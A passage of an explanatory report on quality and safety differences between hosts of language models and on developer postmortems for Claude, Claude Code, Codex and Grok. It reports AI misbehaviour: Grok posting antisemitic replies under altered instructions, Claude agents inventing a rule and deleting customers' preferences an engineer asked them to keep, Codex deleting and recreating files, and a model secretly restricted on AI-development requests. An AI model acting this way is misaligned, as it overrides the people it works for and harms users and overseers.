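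The questions are harder than average for each benchmark. Artificial Analysis also left out parts of the tool-calling test that no longer distinguish between endpoints, according to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*. This avoids a weakness of the 2025 maths test, on which six hosts tied at 28 out of 30 problems.

An endpoint is at parity with the reference if the difference between them could plausibly be chance. Artificial Analysis works out a 95% confidence interval for each test from the variation between repeats, including the reference's own repeats, and combines the three by adding their squares. If the intervals were 6, 3 and 6 points either side of the score, the interval for the average would be

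$$\frac{\sqrt{6^2 + 3^2 + 6^2}}{3} = 3 \text{ points}$$

With an interval of that size, an endpoint at 98% of the reference would pass and one at 93% would not. Even if 15 hosts all served the model faithfully, about half of testing rounds would be expected to flag at least one of them by chance. An endpoint with very erratic results could also pass because its interval was wide. Version 1.1, published in November 2026, tightened the intervals for the long-document test.

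For its index, Artificial Analysis requests the highest reasoning effort, longest output and largest context window each endpoint supports, and it sets the temperature itself, following the developer's recommendation where there is one. Customers who don't change these settings get the host's defaults, which may be worse, so hosts could differ more in everyday use than the index suggests.

### Which endpoints fall short, and why

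The first results covered three models. For GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z AI, the main problem was the output limit. Some hosts cut the model off before it had finished reasoning, and the most restrictive endpoints got half the reference score or less on Humanity's Last Exam. Verma's test of Qwen3-8B showed the same effect on school maths, but the GLM-5.2 limits were on commercial services, and Artificial Analysis had already requested the maximum length each one allowed.

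For gpt-oss-120b, the biggest differences were in tool calls. The reference scored 37% on the tool-calling test, while some endpoints scored only 22%, because hosts parse and format calls differently. Some endpoints also produced far fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same requested effort, a year after Azure had fixed the same symptom. Across GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, the lowest-scoring endpoints produced about half as many output tokens as the reference. Counting output tokens is therefore an easy first check for a customer who suspects a problem with a host, although a short reply can have several causes.

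The combined score can hide how bad a single fault is. An endpoint that scored 22% instead of 37% on tool calls and matched the reference on the other two tests would score about 86% overall. A customer building an agent would lose far more quality than that, while one asking science questions would lose none.

The spread differs a great deal between models:

| Model | Results from | Endpoints measured | Lowest | Highest |
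|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | November 2026 | 15 | Google Vertex, 78% | Amazon Bedrock, 104% |
| GLM-5.2 | October 2026 | 11 | DeepInfra, 73% | FriendliAI, Nebius and Fireworks, 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | August 2026 | 9 | DeepInfra, 97% | DeepSeek, 107% |

The gpt-oss-120b figures come from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. Ten of the 15 endpoints score between 97% and 104%. Novita, Cerebras and Groq score between 90% and 93%, and Together AI and Google Vertex score lowest, at 81% and 78%.

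Neither price nor speed predicts which hosts do badly. CoreWeave is the cheapest, at about 7 cents per task on Artificial Analysis' general benchmark, and it matches the reference exactly. Cerebras is the fastest, at 0.9 minutes per task, and costs about ten times as much as CoreWeave, but it scores 92%. SambaNova, the second fastest, scores 99%.

A host's position also changes over time. Ten hosts appear in both the 2025 maths results and the current index. The two scales differ, since the first is the share of problems solved and the second a percentage of the reference, but the order has changed almost completely:

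| Host | AIME 2025, first results | AIME 2025, 20 August 2025 | Accuracy index, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Nebius | 93.3% | 93.3% | 102% |
| DeepInfra | 93.3% | 93.3% | 98% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% | 97% |
| Novita | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
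| Google Vertex | not tested | 83.3% | 78% |

Amazon went from last place to first. Together AI went from a tie for first to second from last, perhaps because its endpoint changed or because the maths test, which had no tool calls or long documents, could not have exposed the fault. Only Google Vertex was near the bottom both times. Artificial Analysis dates each result and retests endpoints periodically or when a host asks, so a host that fixes a fault can have its score updated, as Azure and Groq did in 2025.

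The GLM-5.2 figures in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* are a good test of the common suspicion that cheap hosts do worse because they quantise. The reference runs at 8 bits. DeepInfra, the cheapest host, labels its endpoint as 4-bit and scored 73%, but Nebius, which also labels its endpoint as 4-bit, scored 100%. The label alone would not have predicted DeepInfra's shortfall. Quantisation may still explain some of it, because two 4-bit copies can behave quite differently, as Kaya's experiments on small models showed. Scaleway, which has no precision label, scored 75%, the score a host would get if it matched the reference on two of the three tests and scored only a quarter as high as the reference on the third. Six of the 17 endpoints, including Z AI's own, had no accuracy score.

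### DeepSeek V4 Pro, where the hosts mostly agree

Hosting providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model released in April 2026, barely differ. In Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro (Reasoning, Max Effort) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*, all nine endpoints score between 97% and 107%, and most are at parity with the reference. This shows that independent companies can serve a very large model almost identically, so publishing a model's weights doesn't have to lead to wide gaps between providers.

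The reason this model does so well is less clear. DeepSeek released many of the weights at 4 bits, so hosts have little reason to compress them further. DeepInfra's 4-bit label may therefore describe the original format here, whereas for GLM-5.2 it describes a reduction. But OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b at about 4 bits, and its hosts range from 78% to 104%. Hosts may have more chances to make mistakes with gpt-oss because its reply format uses separate channels for reasoning and answers. This explanation fits the finding about tool calls, but nobody has tested it directly.

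DeepSeek's own endpoint scored 107%, above the reference. Chance may account for part of the difference. The developer's private software might also parse tool calls better than the open-source engine in the reference, much as Moonshot's Enforcer outperforms plain vLLM. The cache format is another possible cause. Artificial Analysis' references for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 use an 8-bit floating-point cache, and Xu and colleagues found that one Qwen model lost some of its refusals with caches in that format. A host with a 16-bit cache could then have a small advantage over the reference, although nobody has shown that the 8-bit format lowers scores on these three tests. A score of 100% on the index means agreement with one careful deployment, not necessarily the best the weights can do.

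### Protocols, context windows and errors

Even hosts whose replies are equally accurate may not be interchangeable. Li and colleagues studied this with data from the last three months of 2025, collected through AI Ping, a Chinese service that routes requests to many hosts. They treat a hosted model as a service, so they ask which hosts can handle a request at all before asking which handles it best. A host can handle a request only if its endpoint is running, it supports the request's protocol, and its context window is long enough.

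Li and colleagues tested 18 hosts for support of two common protocols, or request formats, which copy the interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic. On average, 12.2 hosts offered a given model through the OpenAI format and 3.6 through the Anthropic format. Kimi K2 Thinking had the highest support for the Anthropic format, at 50% of hosts, and one of the Qwen models had 14.3%.

A host's context window also limits which requests it can take. In October 2026, most hosts of GLM-5.2 offered about a million tokens, but CoreWeave, Together AI and Scaleway offered 262,000. A customer with 200,000 tokens of documents could use any of the 17 endpoints, and one with 300,000 could use 14. If the second customer also needed the Anthropic format, about four would remain, assuming the 29.7% support rate that Li and colleagues found across their models held for GLM-5.2. That customer might then have to accept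 a slow or inaccurate host.

Hosts also report errors inconsistently. Li and colleagues very often found endpoints that returned a success status code with an empty reply, or with an error message in place of the answer. Others reported failures on the host's side as errors in the customer's request. This can distort comparisons between models. A test program that relies on the status code will mark an empty reply caused by an outage as a wrong answer, which lowers the model's score.

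Hosts differed much more in speed than in price. For popular models, most listed prices were within 5% of the developer's own. Speed also changed over time. Several models began replying sooner in the last week of the study than in their first week on offer, so a comparison made at launch soon goes out of date.

Li and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. The data come from one company's customers, with 89% of requests sent from within China, and do not show whether any two hosts gave equally good answers. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which makes money by choosing between hosts and so benefits if hosts differ. Outsiders can check the counts of supported protocols and context windows more easily than the claims about the benefits of routing, and the argument about usable hosts depends mainly on those counts.

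### Do safety results differ between hosts?

The large comparisons measure maths, science, tool calls and reading. Much less has been published on whether a model refuses harmful requests or resists hijacking equally well at different hosts. Durner tested the security of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, on a consumer NVIDIA graphics card with Hugging Face's Transformers library and on a data-centre GPU with vLLM. Some results differed by 10 percentage points or more. Early trials through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, also gave inconsistent results.

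Ten points is a lot compared with the noise from batching, which changed at most 2.39% of safety results in any of the small models Kadadekar tested. But Durner changed the hardware and the engine together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It also wasn't a comparison of two commercial endpoints. Commercial hosts may differ less, because many share the same engine, or more, because they add their own limits and templates.

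The faults that lower capability scores could plausibly also change safety results. While Azure was ignoring the effort setting, customers who asked for high effort got medium. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* found that gpt-oss-120b handled harmful requests less safely at medium effort than at high. If that result applies to Azure's endpoint, the fault made the model noticeably less safe on such requests. Any safety test that recorded the setting as "high" during that time would also have been mislabeled.

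Broken tool calls can make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose a researcher gives Kimi K2 a simulated computer and counts how often it deletes files it should leave alone. On the first vLLM setup, the model would make about a fifth as many tool calls as on the official API, and some of those would fail. The researcher might record very few deletions and mistakenly conclude that the model is cautious. Similarly, an endpoint that returns empty replies could inflate a model's refusal rate if the scoring program counts them as refusals.

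The calls to unavailable tools are also a safety concern. An operator may remove an agent's email tool mid-task and expect the agent to stop using it. On Moonshot's API, the Enforcer makes calls to the removed tool impossible. On a host without that protection, the model can still write the call if it used the tool earlier in the conversation, and the email could go out unless the harness checks each call against the current list of tools.

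## What do developers' own incident reports show?

Customers can compare hosts of an open model with each other and with a reference copy. With a closed model such as Claude, only the developer and a few cloud partners have the weights, so when replies get worse, the best evidence about the cause usually comes from the developer. Since July 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each published an account of such an incident. All three mainly blamed something other than the weights, such as a routing rule, a compiler, a default setting or a line in a system prompt. These accounts contain details that no outsider could have found, but the developer chooses what goes into them, and some of the claims are hard to check.

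### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from normal feedback, and it began investigating only in late August. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025), published on 17 September, traced the problem to three overlapping bugs. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and sells it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, so customers saw different symptoms depending on where they bought access.

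| Bug | Models | Dates in 2025 | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed 4 September | All three services, but very rarely on Vertex AI |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 28 August (Opus) or 2 September (Sonnet) | Anthropic's own API |
| Faulty token selection | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back 4 September (Haiku) and 12 September (Opus 3) | Anthropic's own API |

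The routing bug began while Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a context window of one million tokens. Anthropic had set up separate servers for long requests, and from 5 August about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to them by mistake. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The peak on Amazon Bedrock was 0.18%. Anthropic does not explain why a server configured for long contexts gives worse replies to short requests.

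About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small error rate per request can affect a large share of users. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would need about 45 requests to have a 30% chance of at least one error, and a coding agent can send that many in a single session because every tool call leads to another request. In practice the errors were not independent, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tend to go to the server that handled the first one. One user could therefore get a long run of bad replies while a colleague got none, which helps explain why the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

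The corrupted output came from a misconfiguration of the TPU servers on 25 August. A change meant to speed up the software made the servers occasionally assign a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked questions in English got a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and others got obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

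### How the likeliest token disappeared

The token-selection fault took the longest to understand because one bug had been hiding another. Claude chooses each token at random after applying a top-p cutoff, typically 0.99 or 0.999. The model is too large for one chip, so the token probabilities are spread over tens of chips, and the software has to sort them across those chips.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when it should always pick that token. They added a workaround but did not find the cause until August 2025. The model computes its probabilities in a 16-bit number format (bf16), but the part of the TPU that does this works natively in a 32-bit format (fp32). The compiler, XLA, which turns the model's code into instructions for the chip, may convert some steps to fp32 because this is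 faster. Two steps of the same calculation could then use different versions of the same number.

For example, bf16 can only represent values about 0.002 apart near 0.3. Suppose the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.3012 and 0.3004. The first is higher in fp32, but both round to 0.3008 in bf16, so a step that uses bf16 has a tie and may pick the second. If one step sets the minimum probability at 0.3012 and the next compares that with the token's rounded probability of 0.3008, even the most likely token is excluded.

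On 26 August, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the December workaround, which it thought it no longer needed. But the workaround had also been masking a bug in a different operation, approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly by allowing errors among the improbable ones. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, this operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

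The top-k bug was much worse than the rounding errors that make replies vary with traffic. It could remove a token that was clearly the most likely, while rounding errors can only swap tokens that were nearly tied. It was also hard to catch. Anthropic reports that the bug's behaviour changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and even with whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time. The engineers confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the change there too.

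Anthropic then switched to exact top-k, which by then required less compute than before, and moved some other operations to fp32. The fix also changed the model's behavior slightly, since exact top-k may include different tokens near the top-p cutoff. Anthropic warned that a few customers might want to adjust their top-p setting.

### Why the tests passed

Anthropic tests changes to how Claude runs with benchmarks, safety evaluations, speed measurements and hands-on use by engineers, then releases them to a small "canary" group before the wider rollout. None of this caught the three bugs. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a bad token causes an error halfway through a coding task, the model may correct it, and a benchmark that scores only the finished program will give full marks. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on evaluations whose results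 vary a lot between runs.

The canary releases probably missed these bugs because they did not cause crashes or error messages. The token-selection fault came and went with batch size. The routing error affected under 1% of requests at first, then became serious after a change to load balancing, which nobody had reason to treat as a change to the model. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not connect them to that change. Its privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because they limit when engineers can read customers' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback.

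Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems to catch problems such as the routing error. This suggests its earlier tests did not take the same path as customers' requests.

Anthropic's notices at the time were less complete than its postmortem. The first, which Willison quoted, covered only Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 and attributed 56.5 hours of degraded replies to "a rollout of our inference stack". The next notices are in *Model output quality* (2025), a page on Anthropic's status site, which on 9 September listed the routing bug as resolved. According to the postmortem, the fix finished rolling out on Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September and on Bedrock by 18 September, so customers who relied on the notice could still have had requests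 sent to the wrong servers for another week.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic published a second postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the faults were in the harness, so they affected Claude Code, the Agent SDK (a kit for building agents on the same foundation) and Cowork (an agent for general work), but not customers who called the same models through the API.

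In the earliest change, on 4 March, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort had slightly reduced intelligence but greatly shortened delays on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and a visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. It restored the higher default on 7 April.

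A bug introduced on 26 March did more damage to the affected sessions. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that Claude can see why it made each earlier edit. When a user leaves a session for more than an hour, the cache expires, and the host has to process the whole conversation again at the next message. In an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, a user with 900,000 tokens in the conversation could use up a significant part of the usage limit with one message (quoted in InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). Anthropic therefore decided to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back.

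The program deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If a programmer broke for lunch after Claude had worked out that it must not rename a function because another program depended on it, Claude could later see its own edits but not that conclusion. If the programmer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current step disappeared. Users reported that Claude forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Each deletion also invalidated the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

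This bug passed human and automated code reviews, several layers of tests and daily use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and a separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning happened to suppress it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. It later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

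The last change was a line that Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April, the day it launched Opus 4.7. It told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 words in a final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Anyone who tried Opus 4.7 in Claude Code in its first four days was therefore using it with this instruction.

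As with the 2025 bugs, the changes reached different users at different times, so they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic says it could confirm immediately that its API and inference layer were unaffected, which may mean that the monitoring it built after the 2025 bugs was working. But many of its staff were using an internal version of Claude Code rather than the one customers had. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public version, run a broad set of tests on each model for every system prompt change, and gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence.

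InfoQ also collected complaints that the postmortem does not address. One user said the system prompt still contained the instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced their removal. Others noticed that Claude Code passes some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and that this is visible only in the detailed logs. A customer who selects Opus may therefore receive some output from Haiku instead.

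### Did Anthropic degrade Claude on purpose?

Users complained that models had secretly got worse before these incidents. In 2023, they accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" (The Decoder, *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*), and OpenAI denied making significant changes. Many users later suspected Anthropic of reducing quality to save computing power. This was plausible because demand for Claude had grown very quickly, the service had suffered outages, and Anthropic had introduced usage caps at peak hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it has consistently denied reducing quality in response. In September 2025 it wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load". In April 2026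 it said that it never intentionally degrades its models.

How far that is true depends on what counts as degrading. Anthropic intentionally lowered the default effort, although its own tests had shown a small loss of intelligence. It thought users would prefer faster replies and more room under their usage limits, and it told them about the change in a dialog box. It also chose to delete old reasoning, partly to cut costs by reducing the number of tokens the service had to process again, but the bug that repeated the deletion was an accident. None of this shows that Anthropic quietly weakened the model when its servers were busy, which is what users suspected.

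The most detailed evidence for that suspicion came from one user's logs. According to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Stella Laurenzo of AMD filed the complaint and Ben Vanik analysed the data. The analysis, which Claude itself wrote up, is public as benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. It covers 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls, and it finds that Claude increasingly edited code without reading it first:

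| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |

Claude Code had begun to hide the model's reasoning in March, so the analysis had to estimate its length from the length of the signature attached to each block of reasoning in the logs. In 7,146 blocks where the reasoning was still visible, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March.

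Most of that decline came before 4 March, so none of the three changes in Anthropic's postmortem can explain that part. Cherny, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, offered another explanation, that Claude Code switched to adaptive thinking when Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February. He added that hiding the reasoning changed only what users could see. The date fits the logs well, but the model changed along with the setting, so the comparison with early February probably also mixes two sets of weights. InfoQ observes that the symptoms in the logs closely match Anthropic's three causes, which is more convincing for March than for February.

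In the same discussion, the user who had analysed the logs replied that the shallow reasoning continued at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off, and accused Anthropic of varying the amount of reasoning with load. The logs support that accusation only weakly. From 8 March, the estimated reasoning was about 18% shorter outside working hours than during them, and some of the hourly figures rest on very few blocks (13 for the hour from 1 a.m.). The user's work had also changed a great deal. Requests rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, partly because the user began running many more agents at once. A script that caught Claude trying to stop early went off 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user wrote it in response to the problem, so the count of zero is weak evidence about earlier behaviour.

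Other outside measurements are also inconclusive. Techzine reports that some users took falling benchmark scores as proof of a decline, until the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the scores came from different sets of tests and differed little where the tests overlapped. Nolan cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. The figure for Opus 4.1 was 51%, so this is not evidence of a recent drop. The head of another security firm, TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. Overall, Claude Code did get worse in March and April for reasons that Anthropic has documented, but the claim that the company rationed reasoning by load remains unproven.

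Trust suffered partly because the explanation came late. A consultancy's technology chief quoted by LeadDev noted that the postmortem appeared about seven weeks after the first change. In the meantime, Anthropic's representatives had attributed the complaints to speed improvements and to users' feedback about token use.

### OpenAI finds no single cause

OpenAI had a similar problem in autumn 2025. After it launched GPT-5-Codex on 15 September, more and more users said that its coding agent, Codex, had got worse, although OpenAI's own usage figures did not show a decline. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the Codex team had investigated full-time for a week and found no single large fault. The team blamed several small faults, as well as changes in how people used the product.

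To narrow the search, OpenAI made all its employees use the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on for some users. It then trained statistical models to predict whether users kept using Codex from one hour to the next, based on details such as the software version, time of day, server cluster and hardware. The models gave weak evidence of a problem with some of the older hardware. Direct tests also showed slightly worse performance on that hardware, and OpenAI stopped using it.

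Compaction, in which Codex summarises its own conversation, was another cause. The share of sessions with compaction had risen, and tests confirmed that performance fell with each further summary. OpenAI stopped Codex from summarising earlier summaries and began warning users to keep conversations short. This is direct evidence that repeated summaries carry a risk, although it concerns coding performance and not whether summaries preserve instructions.

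Codex sometimes switched languages in the middle of an answer. In OpenAI's example, an English explanation of a piece of code ends in Korean. The cause was a bug in constrained decoding, which led the model into sequences of tokens unlike those it had seen in training. This can happen, for example, when a model normally writes two closing brackets as a single token but the constraint forces it to write them separately. The text looks the same, but the model then has to continue from an unfamiliar sequence. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. A misconfigured TPU server had caused a similar symptom in Claude two months earlier, so stray foreign words are not enough to identify the underlying fault.

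OpenAI also ruled out several possible causes. It compared the exact tokens its API had sent to the engine over several months and found two extra line breaks around the description of the tools, which made no measurable difference. It tested every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards and two months of prompt changes, and found no regression in either.

This search missed at least one fault. Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traced a slowdown to a security change introduced in version 0.43.0 on 1 October 2025. The change altered the environment variables (settings that programs inherit from the system) that Codex passed to the programs it ran. Fitch explains that some of these programs then switched to a different way of working without reporting an error, but only in release builds on certain computers. OpenAI's tests covered version 0.43.0, but they would have caught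 the fault only on a machine with one of the affected setups. Fitch reported it on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI fixed it that month, more than three months after its release. This account comes from Fitch, who found the bug, but it links to the public code changes.

### Grok's instructions

A few lines in a system prompt can cause far more harmful failures than a 3% drop in a coding score. On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company accidentally restored a set of old instructions when it updated code that feeds into Grok on X at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The instructions were live for 16 hours.

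xAI's engineers found the lines responsible by ablation, the method that Anthropic later used on its own prompt. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. In a thread full of extremist posts, matching the tone meant writing another one. According to xAI, the instructions also led Grok to set aside its core values in some cases in order to be engaging.

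xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in the text of the statement that *groks instructies* reproduces. That is right about what changed on 7 July, but the weights still matter. The instructions did not mention Jews or Hitler, and a model with stronger safety training might have refused to copy the tone of an extremist post. Musk's own explanation at the time was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which describes the model as well as the prompt.

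The instructions may also not have been entirely accidental. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had updated Grok's public instructions to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This resembles one of the lines xAI later described as deprecated. xAI may have reintroduced the old lines by mistake, but it had chosen a similar instruction only days before.

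A second problem appeared in Grok 4 within a week. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web, found the viral posts about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. When users asked for its opinion, it reasoned that it was an xAI product and searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. xAI changed the prompts to address both problems. In the surname case, the faulty July update was still affecting Grok 4's answers through web search results after the update itself had ended.

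### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

The harmful changes described so far were accidents or misjudged trade-offs, but in June 2026 Anthropic deliberately made a model less helpful for some requests without telling the people who sent them. The most detailed account is Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), an article on a partisan site. Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), which carries a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives the same main facts.

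When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, its system card described safeguards against using the model to develop other advanced language models. The safeguards covered areas such as training infrastructure and AI chip design, and would be invisible to users. Anthropic could modify the prompt, apply steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction) or use a small set of extra trained weights. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers called the policy secret sabotage, and on 10 June Anthropic apologised and changed it. Flagged requests now go to another model, and the user sees a notice.

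This difference was intentional. The system answered requests it classed as AI development with an altered version of Fable 5, and other requests with the ordinary version. Anyone who measured Fable 5's skill at AI research through the public service in those two days might have measured the restricted version without knowing it. The policy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement, less than seven weeks earlier, that it never intentionally degrades its models. Anthropic could reply that a safety restriction differs from cutting quality to save money, but a user who got a weaker answer with no warning could not have told which had happened.

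The issue came up again in November 2026, when developers accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning projects. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) notes that the complaints covered a range of uses, including AI research. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic answered in a post that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work" and attributed part of the problem to overcaution, in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made up during a long task. He also confirmed the hidden safeguards of June. People were circulating screenshots of the original system card as proof that those safeguards were still in place.

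The published evidence of sabotage is weak. Huxiu reports that in one experiment that seemed to show it, the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 7% after the researcher, Xinya Du, corrected the setup. Several accusers had asked a rival model to look for sabotage by Claude, a prompt that makes the model more likely to report it. The best-documented case concerns Keeper, a dating company, whose logs show Claude agents deleting members' preferences about skin tone after an engineer had asked them to keep every preference. But Claude had mentioned the deletion to an engineer and in a line of the summary for reviewers. The logs are consistent with what Arbus calls overcaution, in which one agent invents a rule and later agents treat it as settled, and nothing in them points to the serving stack. But after June, outsiders could no longer rule out a hidden safeguard just because Anthropic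 had not announced one.

### Which incidents affected safety?

Only the Grok and Fable 5 incidents clearly involved safety. Grok produced hate speech in public, and the Fable 5 incident involved safeguards that the developer had hidden. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the other faults almost entirely as quality problems, and their reports contain no refusal rates or other safety results for the affected periods.

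| Fault | How long it lasted | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: wrong servers | 30 days to the fix, 44 to the end of its rollout | Quality |
| Claude: corrupted output | 8 days | Quality |
| Claude: token selection | Up to 18 days | Quality |
| Claude Code: lower default effort | 34 days | Quality |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 15 days | Quality, faster use of limits |
| Claude Code: brevity instruction | 4 days | Quality |
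| Codex: altered environment variables | About 100 days | Speed |
| Grok: old instructions | 16 hours | Hate speech |
| Fable 5: hidden safeguards | 2 days | Unannounced limits on AI development |

Some of the quality faults could also have changed safety behaviour, most clearly the token-selection bug. In the earlier toy example of a model choosing between refusing and complying, a top-p cut at 0.95 guaranteed a refusal. An engine that dropped the most likely token would comply instead, however much more likely the refusal was. Nobody has reported that this happened with Haiku 3.5, and a real refusal rarely depends on a single token. But a bug that can drop a highly likely token could turn a refusal into compliance, and Anthropic's safety evaluations did not detect the bug.

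Lower effort might also reduce safety, as it did for gpt-oss-120b on disguised harmful requests. It is unknown whether Claude Opus 4.6 behaved the same way at its lower default. The bug that deleted reasoning left the user's instructions in place, but an agent that had reasoned that an action was dangerous could have lost that conclusion and taken the action.

Codex had a problem of this kind that did not depend on any setting. When it failed to apply a change to a file, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again. If something interrupted it between the two steps, the file was lost. Tibo treats this as a matter of product quality, but it is also a safety problem when an agent has access to someone's work. OpenAI planned to limit these risky edit sequences and train future models to avoid them.

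The durations in the table depend on how visible each fault was as well as how serious. Grok's posts were public and shocking, and xAI began investigating the morning after the update. The faults in Claude and Codex made replies only somewhat worse, and users argued for weeks about whether anything had changed. A serving fault that made a model refuse a few per cent fewer harmful requests would look much more like the Claude and Codex faults than like Grok's, and the people who benefited would have no reason to complain.

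## Can an outsider detect a changed configuration?

Customers who suspect that a model has changed can usually see only its replies, not the precision, the sampling code or any text the host adds to their prompts. Two different replies to the same prompt are weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model can give dozens of replies to one prompt even at temperature zero. A useful test has to show that an endpoint's replies differ from a reference's by more than the reference's replies differ from each other.

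A good test has a low false alarm rate (how often it flags an endpoint that has not changed) and high power (how often it flags one that has). Power usually rises as the tester collects more replies. Benchmarks such as Moonshot's verifier and the Endpoint Accuracy Index measure whether an endpoint does particular tasks as well as a reference. Statistical tests look for any change in the replies, even on tasks with no right answer, such as continuing a paragraph.

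### Comparing two sets of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, need nothing from the endpoint except text. They send the same prompts with the same sampling settings to the endpoint and to a reference, such as a local copy of the published weights. They then line up pairs of replies to the same prompt and count the positions where the text matches. If P is the reference, Q is the endpoint and s is the average number of matches between two replies, the distance between the two is

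$$D = s(P,P) + s(Q,Q) - 2\,s(P,Q)$$

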